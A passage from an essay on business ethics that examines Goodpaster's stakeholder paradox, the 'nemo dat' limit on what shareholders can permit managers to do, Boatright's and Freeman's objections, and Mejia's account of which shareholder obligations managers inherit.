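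But the shareholders own one furnace, not a million little ones, and the manager has one decision to make about it, with ten expected deaths at stake. A million careful motorists may be doing nothing wrong even if they kill ten people a year between them. But a single delivery company that did the same driving, for the same purposes and with the same care, would be doing nothing wrong either. So whatever makes careful driving acceptable, such as the benefit that most of the people at risk also get from the roads, does not depend on how many people own the cars, and it is missing in the case of the furnace.

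Responsibility also need not diminish as more people share it. Goodpaster argues that an individual, an institution and a wider social system can all be responsible for the same event, and that responsibility at one level does not cancel responsibility at another. A shareholder with one share and no information may have very little to answer for, but this does not make the manager less responsible, since she knows about the danger and could end it.

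The sale does change some morally relevant facts. A safe furnace used to cost one man $20 million a year, and now it costs a million people $20 each. This seems to make the neighbours' case stronger, because nobody has to give up very much. If the shareholders were much poorer than the old owner, the money might matter more to them in total than it did to him. They could permissibly keep the old furnace if their circumstances were desperate enough, but so could a sole owner in equally desperate circumstances. Facts like these can change what belongs in *S*, but hiring a manager and selling the shares do not add anything to it by themselves.

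### What loyalty can demand

The principle is supposed to get managers out of the stakeholder paradox by answering Goodpaster's charge that the multi-fiduciary manager breaks faith with the shareholders. If a sole owner would have had to fit the filter, the shareholders never had the right to ask the factory manager to leave it out, so she does not break faith with them by fitting it.

So the manager can be loyal to the shareholders alone, while her other duties limit what this loyalty can require of her. We think of loyalty the same way in private life. A man who refuses to help his brother rob a bank is not being disloyal to his brother, and his refusal does not mean that he owes the bank the same loyalty.

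The principle also applies when the filter is more expensive. Suppose it costs $300 million a year, and the only way to pay for it is to close a factory on which a whole region depends. Perhaps a sole owner could then leave it out, at least while he looked for something cheaper. If so, the manager may leave it out too. But she may not weigh the jobs and the profits against the children's health, find that the children's health matters more, and then count her duty to the shareholders as a further reason to leave the filter out. She already counted the shareholders' interest in the money when she imagined a sole owner. Her duty is to look after that interest, so counting it again would give the money more weight merely because someone other than its owners is looking after it.

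Goodpaster does not claim that this removes all the tension. In a 1994 reply to Boatright, *In Defense of a Paradox*, he and Thomas Holloran defended the stakeholder paradox as a limitation on practical reason that we need not regret, and argued that some paradoxes are better preserved than resolved. This is compatible with the way out he had offered three years earlier, because the principle mostly limits what a manager may do for the shareholders. It gives her little guidance on how generous to be to workers she is about to dismiss after thirty years, when a decent owner might do any of several things. She will still feel torn in such cases, and a manager who no longer did might have drifted into one of the two approaches that Goodpaster rejects.

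### Permissions that come from somebody else

The principle limits only permissions that are supposed to come from the shareholders. Suppose the furnace heats the town's hospital, and an elected council that has seen all the figures licenses it for another two years while the company builds a safe one. The manager may well be permitted to run it, even if the shareholders could not have authorised her to do so without the licence.

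A manager who claims that her permission comes from elsewhere has to say where, and we can check. This answers a critic who might say that the principle is too easy to avoid because any manager can make that claim. If the council issued the licence without seeing the company's measurements, it did not know how great the danger was, so it did not decide that the danger was acceptable. The manager of the furniture factory has an even weaker claim, because she can point only to the fact that no law mentions the solvent, not to any decision about the fumes.

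She might instead rely on the consent of the people at risk. Suppose the owners of the furnace tell all 10,000 neighbours about the danger and offer them $500 a year each to accept it. If 9,990 agree and ten refuse, the manager has permission from the 9,990 to endanger them. But the nemo dat principle also applies to the neighbours, so the 9,990 cannot give her permission to endanger the other ten. The company would have to offer the ten a better deal, pay them to move, or find an authority that could properly overrule them.

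Public authority is puzzling for this reason. If no citizen may lock his neighbour in a cellar, how can any number of citizens authorise a judge to send him to prison? John Locke held in his *Second Treatise of Government* that people cannot give a government more power than they have themselves. Since no individual has arbitrary power over anyone's life or property, he concluded that no government can have it either. He could still allow judges to punish criminals because he thought that everybody would have a right to punish wrongdoers if there were no government. Those who find this right implausible have to say either that judges act wrongly or that their permission comes from something other than the citizens' individual permissions. Goodpaster's suggestion that the principle extends to government therefore raises difficult questions.

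The nemo dat principle fits the other professions better. A father cannot permit a surgeon to sell his daughter's healthy kidney, because he may not sell it himself. For the same reason, a client cannot permit his lawyer to forge a receipt. The lawyer may cross-examine an honest witness aggressively on his behalf, but he could do the same if he represented himself, and the rules of the court permit it in both cases.

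There are also justifications that do not depend on anyone's permission. The manager of the furnace might argue that if she resigned, the shareholders would replace her with someone careless who would double the risk. The strength of this argument depends on whether it is true and on what else she could do. It appeals to the lives she saves by staying rather than to her duty to shareholders, and a sole owner could argue similarly if his only possible buyer were careless. The principle does not refute this argument, but it does mean that she cannot use her duty to shareholders to make up for any weakness in it.

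### What the shareholders may do themselves

The principle also does not determine what belongs in *S*. If the factory manager believes that a sole owner may leave out the filter, she can accept everything Goodpaster says about agents and still leave it out. Someone who thinks that an owner's only duty to the neighbours is to obey the law will conclude the same about a manager. Friedman could probably accept the principle, since he would presumably have held owners to the same law and ethical custom as executives.

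This is a fair description of the principle, but it is hardly a reason to reject it. A rule that thieves cannot pass on ownership is worth having even though it does not tell us who owned the bicycle in the first place. The principle replaces an obscure question with a more familiar one. Most of us have no settled opinion about what the manager of a widely held company owes to people outside it, but we have fairly firm opinions about whether a rich man may give the children next door asthma to save money.

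We should, however, compare the manager with an owner who runs the same kind of business under the same rules of competition. A baker may open a shop opposite another baker's and take all his customers, even if this ruins him, but hardly anybody thinks the first baker may ruin the second by spreading rumours about rats. If we imagine a kindly neighbour with nothing to sell instead of a competing owner, we will forbid managers too much. We also shouldn't assume that everything a successful owner has ever done is in *S*, because then we would allow managers too much.

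### What the community expects

Goodpaster tries to say what belongs in *S*, or at least where to look, by appealing to the expectations of the community. But a community can expect too little. In a town where three generations have worked at the furnace, people may think of an explosion as one of the risks of living there, like flooding. The manager could then satisfy everybody's expectations while exposing the town's children to a danger that she could remove at a cost of $20 per shareholder.

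Part of the answer is that "expect" can mean either "predict" or "demand". A commuter may expect the 8.15 train to be late because it always is, and still expect the railway to run it on time because he has paid for his ticket. The townspeople may likewise predict that the furnace company will put profit first without thinking it is entitled to. Goodpaster must mean demands, since a principle based on predictions would permit whatever managers usually do.

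Demands can also be too low, especially when people do not know what is happening to them. Goodpaster rejects relativism, which he defines as the view that what is good varies with the wants of each person or group. He contrasts it with pluralism, the view that there are several ethical principles, which can conflict, and that none always overrides the others. A pluralist can still think there is a right answer in a particular case, even if finding it requires looking at the details. So Goodpaster would not want to say that the town's low demands make the furnace acceptable. He has to appeal instead to the demands people could reasonably make if they knew about the danger and considered everyone it affects.

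But if only reasonable demands count, we could leave out the community and ask what it would be wrong for the shareholders to do. Mejia comes close to this when he assumes that the shareholders in the comparison do what morality requires of them. This removes the problem of low expectations, but it makes the principle harder to use, because a manager can ask her neighbours what they expect but has to work out for herself what morality requires, and she may get it wrong. It is probably most sensible to treat the community's expectations as evidence about what is wrong. They are good evidence if the people at risk have seen the measurements and had a chance to object, and poor evidence if the measurements were kept from them.

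Community expectations are also vague. If the chance of an explosion were one in a million a year, it would cause an average of one death a century, and many towns would accept that in return for some jobs. The risk becomes tolerable somewhere between one in a thousand and one in a million, but no community has a view on exactly where, so the manager has no answer in the middle of the range. This vagueness does not excuse her at the dangerous end, just as uncertainty about how many drinks make a driver unsafe does not excuse a driver who has had fifteen.

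Lawyers and doctors have less trouble with vagueness, because their professions have written codes and can bar people who break them from practising. A manager, by contrast, needs no licence to run a furniture company. Goodpaster mentions attempts to make management more like a profession, including an oath that members of Harvard Business School's class of 2009 wrote for people with business degrees. An oath may remind a manager of what she already believes, but she can't use it to work out how much to spend on a furnace. Professional codes are also imperfect evidence of what the community expects, since members of the profession usually write them and may set lenient standards for themselves.

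Finally, the community may be divided, and it may be unclear which community counts. The families next to the lacquer works expect clean air, and customers in other cities expect cheap chairs. Goodpaster discusses a company that sells extremely violent video games over parents' objections. He recommends a dialogue between the company, the parents, the police and social psychologists, which he thinks might lead the company to give more weight to the effect on its younger customers. Dialogue is useful when people disagree about how much something matters, although the company must tell the others what it knows. It is less useful when one group is happy for another to bear a danger. If 60% of the country would accept the furnace because they live far away, that gives the manager no reason to think that the 10,000 people beside it have agreed.

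None of these difficulties gives a manager a new permission to harm people. They mean that the principle works best for grave dangers that the people at risk have not accepted, and that it gives much less guidance about smaller or more ordinary harms. A separate worry is whether the principle applies to company managers at all. The argument assumes that the manager acts for the shareholders as the furnace owner's first manager acts for him, and Boatright denies that she does.

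## Whether the principle needs managers to be shareholders' agents

The man who owned the furnace chose his manager, gave her instructions and could dismiss her, but someone with two hundred shares in the furniture company has none of these powers over its manager. John Boatright thought this difference undermined Goodpaster's argument. In 1994, *Business Ethics Quarterly* published his criticism alongside a paper by Freeman, who rejected the paradox for another reason, and a reply from Goodpaster and Thomas Holloran.

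In *Fiduciary Duties and the Shareholder-Management Relation* (1994), Boatright argues that managers' fiduciary duties rest on public policy, rather than on shareholders' ownership of the company or their having a contract or agency relation with its managers. On his view, the law has managers look after shareholders because this arrangement is good for society. If he is right, the nemo dat principle seems not to apply, because it limits what principals can permit their agents to do, and shareholders would not be principals.

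### Owning, hiring and trusting

von Kriegstein (2015), in *Shareholder Primacy and Deontology*, explains why ownership does not get the shareholders very far. To own something is to have a bundle of rights over it, and different owners have different bundles. The owner of a car may drive it to the sea or sell it for scrap, but a shareholder in the furniture company may not take home a chair, even if she has most of the shares. So the fact that shareholders are owners does not tell us whether their bundle includes the manager's undivided loyalty, which is what we wanted to know.

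Perhaps the manager promised shareholders her loyalty. Employment contracts and company charters seldom mention maximising profit, but the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel think managers make an implicit promise to do so, because investors hand over their money expecting managers to put returns first. Von Kriegstein replies that courts have been so reluctant to enforce such a promise that investors could not reasonably rely on it. This reply is less convincing than his point about ownership, since people reasonably rely on many promises that no court would enforce, such as a friend's promise of a lift to the airport. But it puts the burden on shareholders to show that someone made them such a promise.

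Calling managers shareholders' agents does not show that they have an agent's duties to shareholders. A landlord can tell his letting agent which tenant to accept, whereas shareholders can usually vote out a board but cannot tell it what to do from day to day. Economists such as Jensen and Meckling describe managers as shareholders' agents, but Boatright points out that agency theory treats a company's relationships as if they were contracts only to explain how people behave. It does not imply that these contracts create obligations. An economist might similarly explain a marriage as a series of trades without thinking that the husband owes his wife payment for making breakfast. According to *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations*, Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout argued in 1999 that even company law does not work as agency theory says, and that managers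 should act for the benefit of the company itself.

Marcoux's argument from vulnerability doesn't depend on a promise, but von Kriegstein thinks it proves too much. Marcoux says shareholders are vulnerable because their contracts leave a lot unsaid, but employees' contracts do too. Suppose a sprayer spends five years mastering a machine that no other factory uses, because the manager has hinted at a promotion. He is now vulnerable to her in much the same way as a shareholder. If that made her his fiduciary as well, she would have acted wrongly in hiring him, because Marcoux thinks nobody can be loyal in that way to two parties at once. The argument must therefore be flawed, since it would nearly forbid companies to have employees.

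Von Kriegstein argues that vulnerability requires fiduciary duties only when people cannot avoid it, and that shareholders could have bought bonds instead. This does not seem quite right either. A man who has his nose straightened could have avoided being vulnerable to a surgeon, but she still owes him loyalty. Marcoux still needs some feature that distinguishes shareholders from the sprayer, though, and it is hard to think of one.

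### Berle and Dodd

Boatright thinks a debate in the *Harvard Law Review* settled the matter in the 1930s. Adolf Berle, a law professor at Columbia, argued in 1931 that managers hold all their powers in trust for the shareholders. E. Merrick Dodd of Harvard replied the next year that the public increasingly saw companies as having a social service to perform as well as profits to make, and that managers could rightly act on this view. Berle answered that lawyers should not weaken the duty to shareholders until somebody could offer a clear and enforceable set of duties to other people, because otherwise nobody could stop managers from serving their own interests.

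This defence of the duty to shareholders rests on the claim that managers are easier to watch when they answer to one group, not on the claim that shareholders deserve special loyalty. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), written with Gardiner Means, Berle even held that shareholders had weakened their claim to sole loyalty by giving up control, and that the community could demand more of companies once it had a convincing plan. In 1954 he conceded that Dodd had won the argument, at least for the time being.

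The debate shows that someone can defend the duty to shareholders entirely on grounds of policy, but not that the duty has no other ground. For example, a borrower ought to repay a loan because he promised to, and it is also good policy for courts to make borrowers repay. Von Kriegstein allows for something like this when he says that a contract could strengthen the case for shareholder primacy once an independent argument had given it some initial support.

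But if policy is the only ground, the multi-fiduciary approach need not betray anyone. Lawmakers could extend managers' loyalty to employees or neighbours if that worked better, and investors who bought shares afterwards would know the terms. Boatright reports that at least 28 American states had already let directors consider groups other than shareholders. He concludes that Goodpaster's solution to the paradox is inadequate and offers another. His premises suggest an obvious solution, that owing loyalty to everyone may be a bad way to run companies but is not illegitimate in itself.

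This helps lawmakers more than the factory manager. The British drive on the left only as a matter of policy, but a driver who moves to the right because he has thought of a better system wrongs the people coming towards him. The manager likewise took charge of investors' money under the existing arrangement. She could still betray their trust by building the playground, even if a legislature could have told her to build it.

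### The separation thesis

Freeman agreed with Boatright that there was no paradox, but he thought there seemed to be one because of what he called the separation thesis, the idea that business and ethics are two different subjects. Goodpaster feared "business without ethics" and "ethics without business", but Freeman thought neither was possible.

When the philosopher Joakim Sandberg later asked for a more exact account, Harris and Freeman (2008), in *The Impossibility of the Separation Thesis*, described the thesis as an attempt to separate business facts from moral values. They reject it because many of our words and practices involve both. Hilary Putnam's example is "cruel", which both describes an act and condemns it. If the factory hires a sprayer, it makes little sense to ask whether it has given him something of economic or moral value. Harris and Freeman also think that trying to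 separate the two does damage. People who call a decision purely a business matter have already judged some of its effects unimportant, and managers who often hear decisions described this way may come to act on that judgment.

This is a fair criticism of how the manager prepares her budget. If she writes that the filter costs $300,000 and earns nothing, her figures look neutral only because she has left out the asthma. But the paradox remains, because it does not depend on separating business from ethics. It is wrong to treat the families merely as obstacles or to betray investors' trust. Both are moral claims, so they can conflict even if every business decision is also a moral one. Freeman credits his colleague Patricia Werhane with pointing out that Goodpaster's own view of companies does not require the separation thesis. Harris and Freeman also accept that business may involve conflicting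 moral considerations, which they hope will make managers more inventive.

In 1994 Freeman proposed a set of rules for fair contracts. One of them would let anyone who bears a cost from other people's contract, including the forty families, become a party to it and renegotiate the terms. Critics objected that nearly every contract imposes a cost on someone, since a customer who buys one company's chairs does not buy another's. Freeman replied that we should fit our economics to a reasonable moral order rather than the reverse. But any such order would have to distinguish a child's lost lung capacity from a rival's lost sale, which requires knowing which costs wrong people.

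### Goodpaster and Holloran's reply

*In Defense of a Paradox* answers Boatright on the law and then on morality. Goodpaster and Holloran cite the American Law Institute's principles of corporate governance. The Institute is a private body of lawyers and judges whose statements of the law are influential. They read its principles as giving companies an economic objective subject to legal and ethical requirements, which they call "constraints on the objective, not further objectives".

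If the families' health is a constraint on the factory manager, she only has to stop the fumes from harming them. If it were another of her objectives, she would also have to consider building them a clinic.

This distinction is useful but does little to answer Boatright, who could accept it and say that public policy explains both the objective and the constraints. The Institute also says only that companies "may take into account" ethical considerations. This permits the manager to apply the filter but does not require her to, so if she must apply it, the reason has to come from morality.

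On morality, Goodpaster and Holloran quote Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere*. Nagel imagines that you have had a car crash on a deserted road and your friends are badly hurt. You find a house where an old woman is looking after her grandchild. She is too frightened to lend you her car and locks herself in the bathroom. You could make her hand over the keys by twisting the child's arm. The child's pain would be a much smaller evil than your friends' injuries, but most people feel there is a strong reason not to do it. Nagel finds it paradoxical that this kind of respect for the person in front of you "should not give way to an agent-neutral respect free of perspective", which would simply count up everyone's interests.

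Goodpaster and Holloran want to keep the stakeholder paradox for a similar reason. A manager has particular relationships with investors and with the people her decisions affect, and she would lose something morally important if she replaced them all with a single impartial sum. This is a good reason to distrust a formula that tells her exactly what everyone is owed, but not a reason to be torn about the fumes. Nagel's example is of a child whom nobody may hurt for the sake of others, and the children who live next to the factory are in the same position.

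The reply also warns against relying too much or too little on public policy to make capitalism humane. This seems to me its best point against Boatright.

If both the manager's duty and its limits came from policy, she would have no guidance in cases policy doesn't cover, such as the lacquer case.

### The limit without the agency

Suppose Boatright is right all the same, and the manager is nobody's agent. Then she can't rely on the shareholders' permissions. But this hardly improves her defence of exposing the families to the fumes, because those permissions never covered it. If exposing them would normally be wrong, she now has to find a permission somewhere else.

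A trustee who looks after money for two orphans aged three and five is not their agent, because they did not appoint her and cannot instruct her. She still may not rob a bank for them. Her duty to promote their interests is strong, but it does not permit every means of doing so. Guardians and parents are in the same position. The limit therefore seems to apply to anyone who looks after another person's interests, whether or not that person gave them the job.

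ProMarket (2021) relies on agency for a conclusion that does not need it. The article argues that shareholders who want an executive to sell tobacco to children are asking her to do on their behalf what ethics forbids them to do directly, and that an agent may not do what is forbidden to the principal. But it has already explained that selling tobacco to children is wrong because they cannot judge the risks well and suffer more lasting damage than adults. Those reasons apply equally if the profits go to shareholders who cannot instruct her, or to the orphans.

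We can also restate the principle so that it applies to whoever created the manager's role. On Boatright's view, this is the public, acting through its lawmakers. Let *A* contain everything they have actually authorised managers to do by giving them a duty to shareholders, and let *L* contain everything they could rightly authorise. If *R* contains what becomes permissible for the manager because she has this duty, then:

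*R* ⊆ *A* ∩ *L*

The duty can make an act permissible only if lawmakers have authorised the act and had the right to authorise it. But lawmakers can do things that shareholders cannot, such as sending a bailiff to seize a sofa, so *L* may contain acts that no owner could permit. Boatright's view might therefore give the manager a better defence than she had before.

### Whether public policy could license the fumes

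She might say that lawmakers told managers to serve shareholders because society does best that way. She might add that some people lose from every good policy, and this time they happen to be the forty families.

Whether this argument works depends partly on whose interests the policy was meant to serve. Von Kriegstein notes that Boatright sometimes seems to claim only that shareholder primacy is best for the groups that have contracts with a company. In that case, the argument leaves out the families and cannot justify injuring them, just as members of a golf club cannot justify dumping rubbish next door by showing that every member benefits. If the policy is meant to serve society as a whole, the children's asthma counts against it. *The Anatomy of Corporate Law*, a textbook that von Kriegstein quotes, takes roughly this second view, saying that the law should advance the welfare of shareholders,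 employees, suppliers and customers without undue sacrifice to third parties.

Having managers serve only shareholders could still be a good policy on balance. Suppose that a company whose manager serves only shareholders produces $1 million a year more for society, on average, than one whose manager serves everybody. Suppose also that one company in a hundred would have to spend $300,000 a year to stop seriously injuring its neighbours. Requiring those companies to spend it would cost $3,000 a year per company, averaged across all companies, and leave $997,000 of the benefit. So even a very good argument for serving only shareholders is not an argument for injuring third parties on the shareholders' behalf.

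A defender of the fumes would have to show that the requirement would destroy the rest of the benefit. Berle's worry suggests how it might. If managers could excuse any expense by mentioning the community, shareholders would struggle to catch the lazy ones. This is a serious objection to a vague duty to serve the community, but a much weaker one to a duty not to injure the neighbours, because an auditor can check that the filter exists and that the air is cleaner.

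The manager is probably best compared to a defence lawyer, who may argue for a client she believes is guilty. We let her ignore some reasons for convicting him because a prosecutor will present them and a judge will keep the trial fair. Perhaps lawmakers similarly let managers concentrate on profit because regulators will protect the air. But this division of labour works only if the others can do their part. A lawyer who hid the murder weapon could not defend herself by saying that finding evidence was the prosecutor's job. Likewise, the manager cannot leave the air to regulators when no regulator has seen the factory's measurements.

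Lawmakers might instead decide the question openly, like the council that licensed the furnace after seeing all the figures. If they allow the solvent for three more years, the manager may have permission to keep using it, but a sole owner with the same factory would too. If the law allowed only companies with shareholders to release the fumes, the families could ask why a thousand owners may expose their children to them when a sole owner may not. Lawmakers might cite jobs or cheap chairs, but a sole owner could provide those too. The permission would come from the decision about the fumes, and the manager's duty to shareholders would add nothing to it.

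It is harder to say how much harm lawmakers could license. A strict consequentialist would let them license any harm if the benefits were large enough. Goodpaster disagrees. He says that, in Catholic social thought's understanding of the common good, the dignity of individuals can never be traded off against the good of the community. He would need to explain why this does not forbid building roads, on which some people will certainly die, though it is easier to see why it would forbid injuring children in secret.

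Boatright's view does not require the consequentialist answer. As von Kriegstein points out, someone can judge how companies should be run by what is best for society without thinking that all moral questions should be settled that way. Even committed defenders of shareholders can agree, since the Cato Institute's *Business Ethics Gone Wrong* treats Friedman's limits as side constraints on the pursuit of shareholders' interests.

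### What still depends on agency

So the manager cannot justify wronging the families by citing her duty to shareholders, whether or not she is their agent. On Boatright's view, too, she can fit the filter without breaching that duty, because the lawmakers who created it either did not extend it to the fumes or could not properly have done so without the kind of decision just described.

Asking what a sole owner could do is a less reliable test if managers are not shareholders' agents. Shareholders' own permissions limit what their agents may do, but without that relationship the test only helps us notice when a manager is relying on her role to excuse something we would otherwise condemn. It could also be too lenient. Lawmakers might let a rich woman give as much as she likes to a political party but forbid companies to give anything, because they think companies already have too much influence.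 A manager who asked only what an owner could do would overlook the ban on company donations.

Shareholders' wishes also matter less on Boatright's view. If the manager were their agent, a unanimous request to turn the factory into a ballroom would give her a good reason to do it. On Boatright's view her duty exists for the public's sake, so the request counts only as far as public policy gives it weight. For the same reason, it is less clear that shareholders could release her from the duty whenever they liked. Similarly, a patient who can excuse his doctor from visiting him cannot excuse her from reporting a dangerous infection, because the reporting rule protects other people too.

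Agency matters most to Goodpaster's claim that a company's conscience extends the consciences of its principals. If shareholders are not principals, the company's conscience cannot extend theirs in this way, and a manager does not inherit a duty to give to charity just because each shareholder has one. She may still have charitable duties of her own, as may the company if it can have duties at all. Mejia therefore addresses his account of inherited obligations to defenders of shareholder primacy, who think of managers as shareholders' agents. Anyone who accepts that description has to say which of the shareholders' obligations managers inherit, as well as accept the limit on managers' permissions.

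## Which of the shareholders' obligations pass to managers

A dentist who owns two hundred shares in the furniture company has many obligations. He has promised to drive his sister to the airport, he ought to give something to charity, and he must not make other people's children ill. As a part-owner, he also shares an obligation to pay the lacquer sprayers. The factory manager obviously has to pay the sprayers, and she does not have to drive his sister to the airport. But should she give company money to charity because he and every other shareholder ought to be charitable?

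Mejia sorts defenders of shareholder primacy into three groups by how much they think managers owe to outsiders. Friedman, John Hasnas and Elaine Sternberg hold what he calls minimal versions, on which managers must obey the law and meet a few basic obligations, such as keeping contracts and avoiding deception, theft and coercion. On maximal versions, which Mejia attributes to Goodpaster, Samuel Mansell and Hasko von Kriegstein, managers owe outsiders everything that shareholders do. Mansell, for example, argued in 2013 that if shareholders have a duty to make other people's interests their own end, those interests automatically become part of the company's objective. Mejia himself defends an encompassing version, which demands more than the minimal versions but less than the maximal ones.

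The maximal label fits von Kriegstein rather awkwardly. *Professionalism, Agency, and Market Failures* (von Kriegstein 2016) criticises Goodpaster for assigning managers the duties of everyday life without asking how competition changes them. Von Kriegstein thinks managers inherit all the obligations that shareholders have as competitors in a market, but these are far fewer than the obligations of friends and neighbours. He could easily disagree more with Goodpaster about an actual budget than with Mejia.

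Mejia also uses "agent" broadly enough to include trustees, so someone who agrees with Boatright can still follow Mejia's argument, provided she thinks managers act on the shareholders' behalf.

### Obligations that leave a choice

Mejia calls an obligation nonelective if we have to meet it on every occasion, as with the obligation not to hold anyone in slavery. He calls it discretionary if it binds everybody but leaves some choice about when and how to meet it. For example, someone who gave generously to famine relief in March may spend his spare money on a holiday in April.

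Someone can have an obligation to help others and still be free to decline on particular occasions. A rich man who never helped anybody would have failed in this obligation, even if we could not name the day on which he should have helped. Mejia's distinction is not simply between helping people and leaving them alone, because some obligations without this freedom also require action. The manager has to pay the sprayers, for example, and being generous in March does not excuse her from paying them in April.

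Philosophers have traditionally discussed this as a distinction between perfect and imperfect duties, although Schroeder writes that they have virtually no consensus on what imperfect duties are. Mejia chose new names to isolate the question of latitude from the others. Some moral theories have no place for his second category. Strict consequentialists think we must always do whatever produces the most good, so they allow no latitude about charity, and some libertarians think charity is not an obligation at all.

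### Why charity stays with the shareholders

Mejia sets two conditions for an obligation to pass to managers. It must be one that shareholders would have if they ran the business themselves, and one that shareholders who act morally would want their manager to fulfill for them.

The dentist's promise to his sister fails the first condition because it has nothing to do with running a furniture company. The obligation to give to charity is a harder case. Mejia thinks people who grow richer through a company ought to share some of the gain with those who are worse off, so this obligation meets the first condition whenever the company does well, but he argues that it usually fails the second.

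One reason is that shareholders differ in what they can afford and in which causes they care about. Suppose the company has a thousand equal shareholders, and the manager gives a children's hospital 5% of the $700,000 left after she has fitted the filter. Each shareholder contributes $35, which may be too much for one who cannot pay her rent and is too little for a millionaire. If the manager pays out the money as dividends instead, each shareholder can give what he or she ought to, and $35 helps the hospital about as much whoever sends it.

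Mejia's other reason is that people express themselves through how they meet discretionary obligations. He borrows an example from George Rainbolt, who says that being free to choose how he shows his wife he loves her matters to them both, because his choices then express more of his feelings. If a husband's secretary chose all the presents, they would express less of what he feels. But charity is less intimate than marriage, and a hungry person may not care whether a meal expresses the giver's personality, so the argument from differing circumstances seems stronger.

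Mejia does not rely on Friedman's point that executives lack expertise in social problems, because he thinks it begs the question. If managers were obligated to give to charity, doing it well would be part of their job, and companies ought to look for people who could do it well.

One exception is that shareholders can agree to give through the company, as in Mejia's example of the retailer Target, which devotes 5% of its profits to charitable causes. Someone who buys shares in a company with a well-advertised policy of this kind has tacitly agreed to it. A manager may also give company money away to attract customers. She should then choose whichever cause brings in the most money, and Mejia does not count this as charity.

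Schroeder proposes that groups, rather than individuals, hold imperfect duties. If so, perhaps the thousand shareholders together owe something to charity, and it is less obvious that each should fulfill that duty alone. But the group that owes it might equally be everyone with money to spare, most of whom own no shares in the furniture company.

The dentist might keep his dividend and give nothing. That would be a failing in him, but it would not entitle the manager to withhold his money, just as a landlord's stinginess does not entitle a letting agent to keep some of the rent.

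### Why the stricter obligations do pass

Managers have some nonelective obligations without inheriting them from shareholders. A manager must not murder a competitor, but she has this obligation as a human being and would have it even if she had never met a shareholder. Mejia agrees, but argues that other nonelective obligations depend on context. Nobody owes the sprayers wages just by being human, so we have to ask who does owe them and who ought to pay.

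According to Mejia, nonelective obligations pass to managers because they bind all the shareholders in the same way, and meeting them separately would defeat the purpose of having a manager. If a thousand shareholders each paid an equal share of a sprayer's $800 weekly wage directly, the sprayer would receive a thousand payments of 80 cents. The shareholders hired a manager largely to avoid this, and they have no reason to take over the task themselves, because no shareholder's tastes or finances affect what the company owes the sprayer.

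The argument is even shorter for obligations not to do something. Although the dentist can give to charity when the manager gives nothing, he cannot meet an obligation not to release the fumes while she releases them. She controls the spraying room, so if she does not meet the obligation, nobody will. Each shareholder gains $300 a year from the missing filter, but a conscientious one cannot use that money afterwards to undo the damage to a child's lungs.

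Mejia says that once a manager has identified a nonelective obligation, it is clear to her how to meet it. This seems too optimistic. She must protect the children, but she can choose to fit the filter, switch to a water-based lacquer or stop spraying altogether, and the shareholders may have strong views about which.

Mejia argues that minimal versions ask too little of managers, using Denis Arnold's 2003 account of the oil company Texaco in Ecuador. According to Arnold, villagers reported dead cattle with rotted stomachs, ruined crops and lakes without fish, and the water that many communities drank and bathed in contained high levels of carcinogens. He also says that Texaco obeyed the law, kept its contracts and did not deceive, steal from or coerce anyone. The facts and the long litigation that followed are contested, but if Arnold's account is right, the managers met every requirement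 on the minimal list. Yet no decent shareholder who ran the wells himself would think his profits justified that much harm. The list is therefore too short, though Friedman could reply that his own version also includes ethical custom.

We can now say how much of Goodpaster's view Mejia accepts. Let *N*ₛ be the nonelective obligations that bind shareholders as shareholders. With *D*ₛ and *D*ₘ as before for all the obligations of shareholders and of managers, Mejia holds that:

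*N*ₛ ⊆ *D*ₘ, but *D*ₛ ⊄ *D*ₘ

So he rejects the duty reading of the nemo dat principle but keeps the permission reading. These positions are compatible. A babysitter does not take on the parents' obligation to save for their son's education, but the parents still cannot give her permission to starve him.

### Drowning children and donated medicine

Some obligations to help are much stricter than the duty of charity. The philosopher Peter Singer imagined someone walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Nobody else is there, and she can save the child and would only get her clothes muddy. She must do so even if she helped somebody last week or prefers to help the elderly.

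*Which Duties of Beneficence Should Agents Discharge on Behalf of Principals?* (Mejia 2020) bases its argument on two kinds of leeway that Mejia's earlier paper treated as one. Discretion is leeway over whether to help on a given occasion, and latitude is leeway over how, when and whom to help. If I overhear a lost tourist and nobody else in the street speaks his language, I have some discretion, since I may sometimes be too tired to stop, but little latitude, because the only way to help is to give him directions now. Giving to charity allows both kinds of leeway, while rescuing a drowning child allows neither. Mejia concludes that managers must carry out rescues like the child's on the shareholders' behalf, and that they must also meet obligations like the one to the tourist, though they may sometimes decline to help.

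His main example is an earthquake that leaves thousands of people needing blood transfusions. A very profitable multinational has a branch in the country, and only this branch has access to medical workers who know the difficult terrain. It can supply the blood at little risk or cost. As with the child in the pond, doing nothing would have grave consequences, helping would require only a minor sacrifice, and only the company can help.

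The last of these features explains why the duty of rescue passes to the manager and the duty of charity does not. If the company could only send money, the shareholders could send it themselves. But the dentist cannot dispatch a medical network, so a shareholder who cares about the victims has to want the manager to do it. Similarly, Mejia's 2019 paper treats the drug company Merck's donation of its medicine Mectizan as a promising example of a nonelective duty of rescue, because Merck was uniquely able to meet a serious need without a significant sacrifice by its shareholders.

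The difficulty is that all four features come in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* describes a continuum from weak obligations, such as attending to a friend's welfare, to strict ones, such as helping an injured person in the next seat. Fordham University's Gabelli School, where Mejia taught, gives an example from the middle. A hurricane has displaced hundreds of people, and a manufacturer could turn two warehouses into temporary housing at a small cost to its profits. Mejia thinks it should. But if the town has empty hotels, the manufacturer is not uniquely placed to help, and its managers may have more of a choice. A pandemic raises the same problem on a larger scale, since many companies could help but few are uniquely placed to. Mejia discussed that case in a commentary, *The Peculiar Nature of the Duty to Help During a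 Pandemic*.

Mejia's later summaries put more stress on the obligations managers inherit. *Moral obligations to third parties required by fiduciary duties to principals* (Mejia, 2023) claims that agents must fulfil many of their principals' moral obligations, and he told the Gabelli School that managers inherit most of the shareholders' obligations. This is consistent with his earlier view that managers have only some of the obligations of ordinary people, because shareholders, as shareholders, have fewer obligations than ordinary people do.

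### What shareholders want and what they may want

When a doctor cannot consult an unconscious patient, she tries to do what the patient would have wanted. Mejia thinks managers are usually in this position, since they seldom meet the shareholders. But he asks what moral shareholders would want, because if we asked only what actual shareholders want, a manager whose shareholders favoured unfair business practices would be obliged to adopt them.

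The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales took the other approach in their 2017 article "Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value". As Mejia describes their account, many shareholders care about other people as well as money, and managers should act on those concerns. Hart and Zingales therefore agree with Mejia that managers owe more than the minimal versions require, but their reason depends on what shareholders happen to care about.

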